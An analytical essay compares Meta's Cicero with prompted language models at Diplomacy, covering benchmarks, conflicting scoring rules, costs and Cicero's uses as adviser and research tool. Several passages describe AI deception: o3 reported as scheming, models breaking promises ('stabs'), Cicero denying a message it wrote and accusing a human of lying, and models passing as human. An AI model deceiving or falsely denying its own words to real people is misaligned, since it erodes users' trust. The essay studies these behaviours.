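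The chart also shows the opposite of what Every reported in June 2025, when it described OpenAI's o3 as scheming and Claude as often choosing peace over victory. The models may have changed, or the way lying is measured may have. Suppose one model sends 100 messages containing 20 promises and breaks 8 of them, while another sends 300 messages containing 20 promises and breaks 10. The second model breaks more of its promises (50% against 40%), but its broken promises are a smaller share of its messages (3.3% against 8%). A chart of "lying" could rank either model higher, depending on which of these rates it uses.

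Softmax's *Cogplomacy* avoids part of this problem. Players in this online league can attach formal pledges to their messages, such as a promise to stay out of a province, and the software records every breach as a "stab." This gives an exact count of broken pledges, but it can't distinguish a lie from a change of plan, and it misses promises that players make only in prose.

The league doesn't rank models, because contestants submit only a prompt and Claude plays every seat that isn't run by a simple script. Even so, the ratings of the top seven entries ranged from 850 to 1158 after 475 rounds. Some of that spread may be luck, but it suggests that if each model were tested with only one prompt, its rank would partly depend on how well the prompt suited it.

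### Seven tests and several scales

The published results may not be directly comparable, so the table below shows what each one measured. The first two rows come from Bakhtin and colleagues and from Wongkamjan and colleagues, and the third from *DipLLM*.

| Test | Player tested | Opponents | Version | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blitz league, 2022 | Cicero | Six people | Full-press, to 1908 | Sum of squares |
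| Games with informed players, 2024 | Three to five copies of Cicero | Two to four people | Full-press | Games won, centers |
| DipLLM, 2025 | A fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model | Six copies of another program | No-press | Sum of squares |
| 2025 benchmark | Prompted models as France | Six copies of Devstral-Small | Full-press, to 1925 | Years survived, centers, bonus for an early win |
| Every's tournament, 2025 | 18 prompted models | One another | Full-press | First to 18 centers |
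| Diplomacy Arena | 15 models | Not stated | Not stated | Normalized score |
| Cogplomacy | Prompts for Claude | One another | Full-press | Share of centers, converted to a rating |

Converting one measure into another would not help, because they can rank the same two results differently. Suppose that France plays two games that both stop at the end of 1925. In the first, it finishes with 12 centers and two rivals have 11 each. In the second, it finishes with 11 centers and four rivals have 6, 6, 6 and 5.

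| France's result | Share of centers | 2025 benchmark | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 centers, rivals on 11 and 11 | 35% | 37 | 144/386 = 37% |
| 11 centers, rivals on 6, 6, 6 and 5 | 32% | 36 | 121/254 = 48% |

Under sum-of-squares scoring, France does much better in the second game, because no rival is close to it. The other two measures favor the first game. A player that knows the scoring rule will also play differently under each one, so scores could not be fairly converted from one rule to another even with a complete record of the final boards.

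The opponents are a larger obstacle to comparing o3 with Cicero, since success against copies of one program may not carry over to games against people. If o3 beats a small model, people beat that model, and Cicero beats people, either o3 or Cicero could still be the stronger player.

### Cicero against a current model

Only a direct match, or games against the same kind of people, could show whether Cicero or a prompted model is stronger. DipLLM's games come closest to a direct match, but DipLLM was fine-tuned on Diplomacy and the players exchanged no messages. None of the tests in the table had a prompted model play against people.

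Noam Brown, who co-led work on Cicero and now works at OpenAI, was asked about this in a mid-2025 Latent Space podcast interview, *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*. He thought Diplomacy would make a great benchmark. He had not tried OpenAI's reasoning models on it himself, but his understanding was that the models "don't do very well right now." That impression was second-hand, and several generations of models have been released since.

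Brown used to think that a program acting among others had to model them explicitly, as Cicero does with its anchor policy and piKL. He now expects a sufficiently capable model to work out for itself that other players have motives and plans. In the prediction tests by Ni and colleagues, GPT-6-Sol did much worse than DipNet. These results don't yet support his view in Diplomacy, but the model had too little help for them to refute it.

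He also calls harnesses, his word for scaffolds, "a crutch" that models will eventually do without. He would rather see a model fail a test and then improve than pass with the help of a harness engineers built for it. He makes an exception for a tool that lets the model check whether a move is legal. By this standard, part of the credit for the 2025 results belongs to the software that found the paths and listed the orders.

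The distinction may not last, because a model that can write and run its own programs could build a search over possible orders during the game. That would make it a general model with a planner, though its improvised planner might not be as good as the one Meta's researchers spent years developing.

Duffy and colleagues cite a 2025 finding that unmodified language models did well in games that reward self-interest but struggled in those that require coordination, although better prompts helped a good deal. This could be a weakness in Diplomacy, which rewards both self-interest and coordination, often on the same turn.

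A proper match would be expensive, mainly because of the people. In Meta's no-press tournament, an average over 50 games had a standard error of about four points, so single scores had a standard deviation of about 4 × √50, or 28 points. If Cicero and a prompted model each played separate games against six people, then to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of d points, each would need about

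n = 2 × (2.8 × 28 / d)²

games. For a difference of 12 points, about as large as Cicero's lead over an equal share in its league, the formula gives 85 games for each program. For a difference of five points, it gives about 490.

Wongkamjan and colleagues paid each player at least $70 per game. At that rate, six people cost $420 per game, so the smaller experiment would cost about $71,000 and the larger one about $410,000. Volunteers on a website would be much cheaper, as they were for Meta in 2022, but researchers would now have to decide whether to tell them about the program. Brown thinks people looking for a bot could spot Cicero more easily today, while current models can pass as human.

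Matches without people would cost far less. Researchers outside Meta have already run Cicero, so they could run hundreds of games between it and prompted models. If Cicero lost, though, it might be only because it predicted that the other players would act like people. The experiment would be more informative if it also measured how well each program predicted the other's orders.

### What each kind of player costs

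A prompted player is much cheaper to build than Cicero, which needed human game records, intent labels, filters and a lot of hardware. Meta's team used 256 graphics processors for one of its models and 128 for another. At an assumed rental price of $2 per processor per hour, running both sets would cost about $18,000 a day. Good Start Labs' unfinished training run cost about $30,000, which is less than two days' rent for those processors.

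In Softmax's league, by contrast, someone can create a new player in an afternoon by writing a prompt. The underlying model cost far more to train than Cicero did, but its developer spreads that cost over all the model's uses, and whoever runs the Diplomacy player pays only for the text the model processes.

The advantage of general models grows when the rules change. Chan could get Claude to play a variant set in ancient China by describing it in the prompt. Cicero would need new networks for a new map, and most variants have no large collection of human games to train them on.

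Running costs are closer. A game in the 2025 benchmark cost $0.75 with Mistral-Small and $12.50 with o3, including the six opponents played by Devstral-Small. If Devstral-Small costs as much per seat as Mistral-Small, which is the same size, the opponents account for about $0.64 and o3 for about $12. At that rate, a game with seven o3 players would cost about $83.

Cicero's league games averaged 1.8 hours on seven machines, or about 12.6 machine-hours per game. At $2 per processor-hour, a game would cost about $25 with one processor in each machine and about $200 with eight. The actual cost depends on hardware and prices, but Cicero was probably no cheaper to run than o3 playing one seat, and may have been much more expensive.

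The comparison is slightly unfair to both sides. The benchmark games could last 17 game years longer than Cicero's, so o3 would have cost less in a game as long as Cicero's. But a prompted player that reconsidered its orders after every message, as Cicero does, would need many more requests.

The claim about cost is largely right for anyone starting from scratch. For a researcher who already has Cicero's networks, the cost of building them is irrelevant, and the choice depends on what the agent is for.

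### What Cicero can still do

The argument's last step, that Cicero is useful only for winning, is its weakest. Anyone who wants to know why Cicero chose an order can look at the probabilities it assigned to the opponents' moves and the score it calculated for each alternative. A prompted player's written reasons are easier to read but less reliable.

Brown recalls in the interview that many AI safety researchers liked Cicero for a related reason. A separate reasoning system steered its language model by basing messages on concrete actions that people could read and change. Several researchers told him they saw this as a promising way to make AI systems safe. But people who can read Cicero's plan still have no assurance that it will be the same a minute later.

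Explicit values also help people who want to learn. Brown says that working on a game program requires enough understanding to tell a brilliant move from a bug, so he studied Diplomacy seriously, entered tournaments and watched commentaries. He also learned from Cicero's moves that people usually wouldn't make. He won the world championship in 2025, and although he did not use Cicero during the tournament, he thinks that taking inspiration from its play helped. This is weak evidence that studying Cicero's play helps people learn, because he is only one player and had also practiced for years.

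The experiment by Gu and colleagues, in which Cicero's advice helped novices over a dozen games, is better evidence. The human player stays in charge, so Cicero doesn't have to pass as a person or keep promises, and the player can rewrite any clumsy message it suggests. The design therefore uses Cicero's planning and makes its weaknesses in conversation less important.

A dozen games are too few to measure how much the advice improved results. Gu and colleagues also tested only Cicero as an adviser, so the experiment doesn't show that a specialized agent is needed. A current general model could explain a plan, answer questions about it and adjust to a beginner's level, none of which Cicero was designed to do. The model's suggestions would be less useful if it misjudged what neighboring powers were about to order, and a novice might not notice. The experiment could be repeated with advice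 from Cicero, from a general model, and from a general model that can consult Cicero's planner.

Specialized agents have also become research tools. DipNet helped to train DipLLM and served as an opponent in the tests by Ni and colleagues, and the deception detector in *Should I Trust You?* uses one of Cicero's reward models. These programs are practical opponents because their parameters don't change, so scores against six copies of DipNet will still be comparable in 2030. Developers replace commercial models every few months and withdraw old ones, so a score against a particular chatbot may be impossible to reproduce two years later.

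Cicero's dialogue model is the part least likely to remain useful. Brown says the quality of the language models available at the time held the project back. Cicero occasionally denied having written a message, then accused the other player of lying when they pointed out that it was still in the chat. People who weren't expecting a bot attributed this to tiredness or drinking. Duffy and colleagues also infer from Wongkamjan and colleagues' analysis that specialized training in communication may matter less than researchers had assumed.

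A current model could write the messages while Cicero's planner supplied the intents. It would probably remember the conversation better and explain its proposals more convincingly. Its messages would still need to be checked for contradictions with the plan, perhaps more strictly, since a more persuasive message does more harm when it is wrong. The planner would also have to learn how people respond to the new model's messages, because its predictions are based on conversations between human players.

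Cicero's training method may remain useful longer than the program. Brown warns that the kind of self-play that worked in chess and Go would make general models behave strangely. Meta's team had a similar problem with DORA. A penalty for drifting from human behavior remains one of the few remedies that researchers have tested in games against people.
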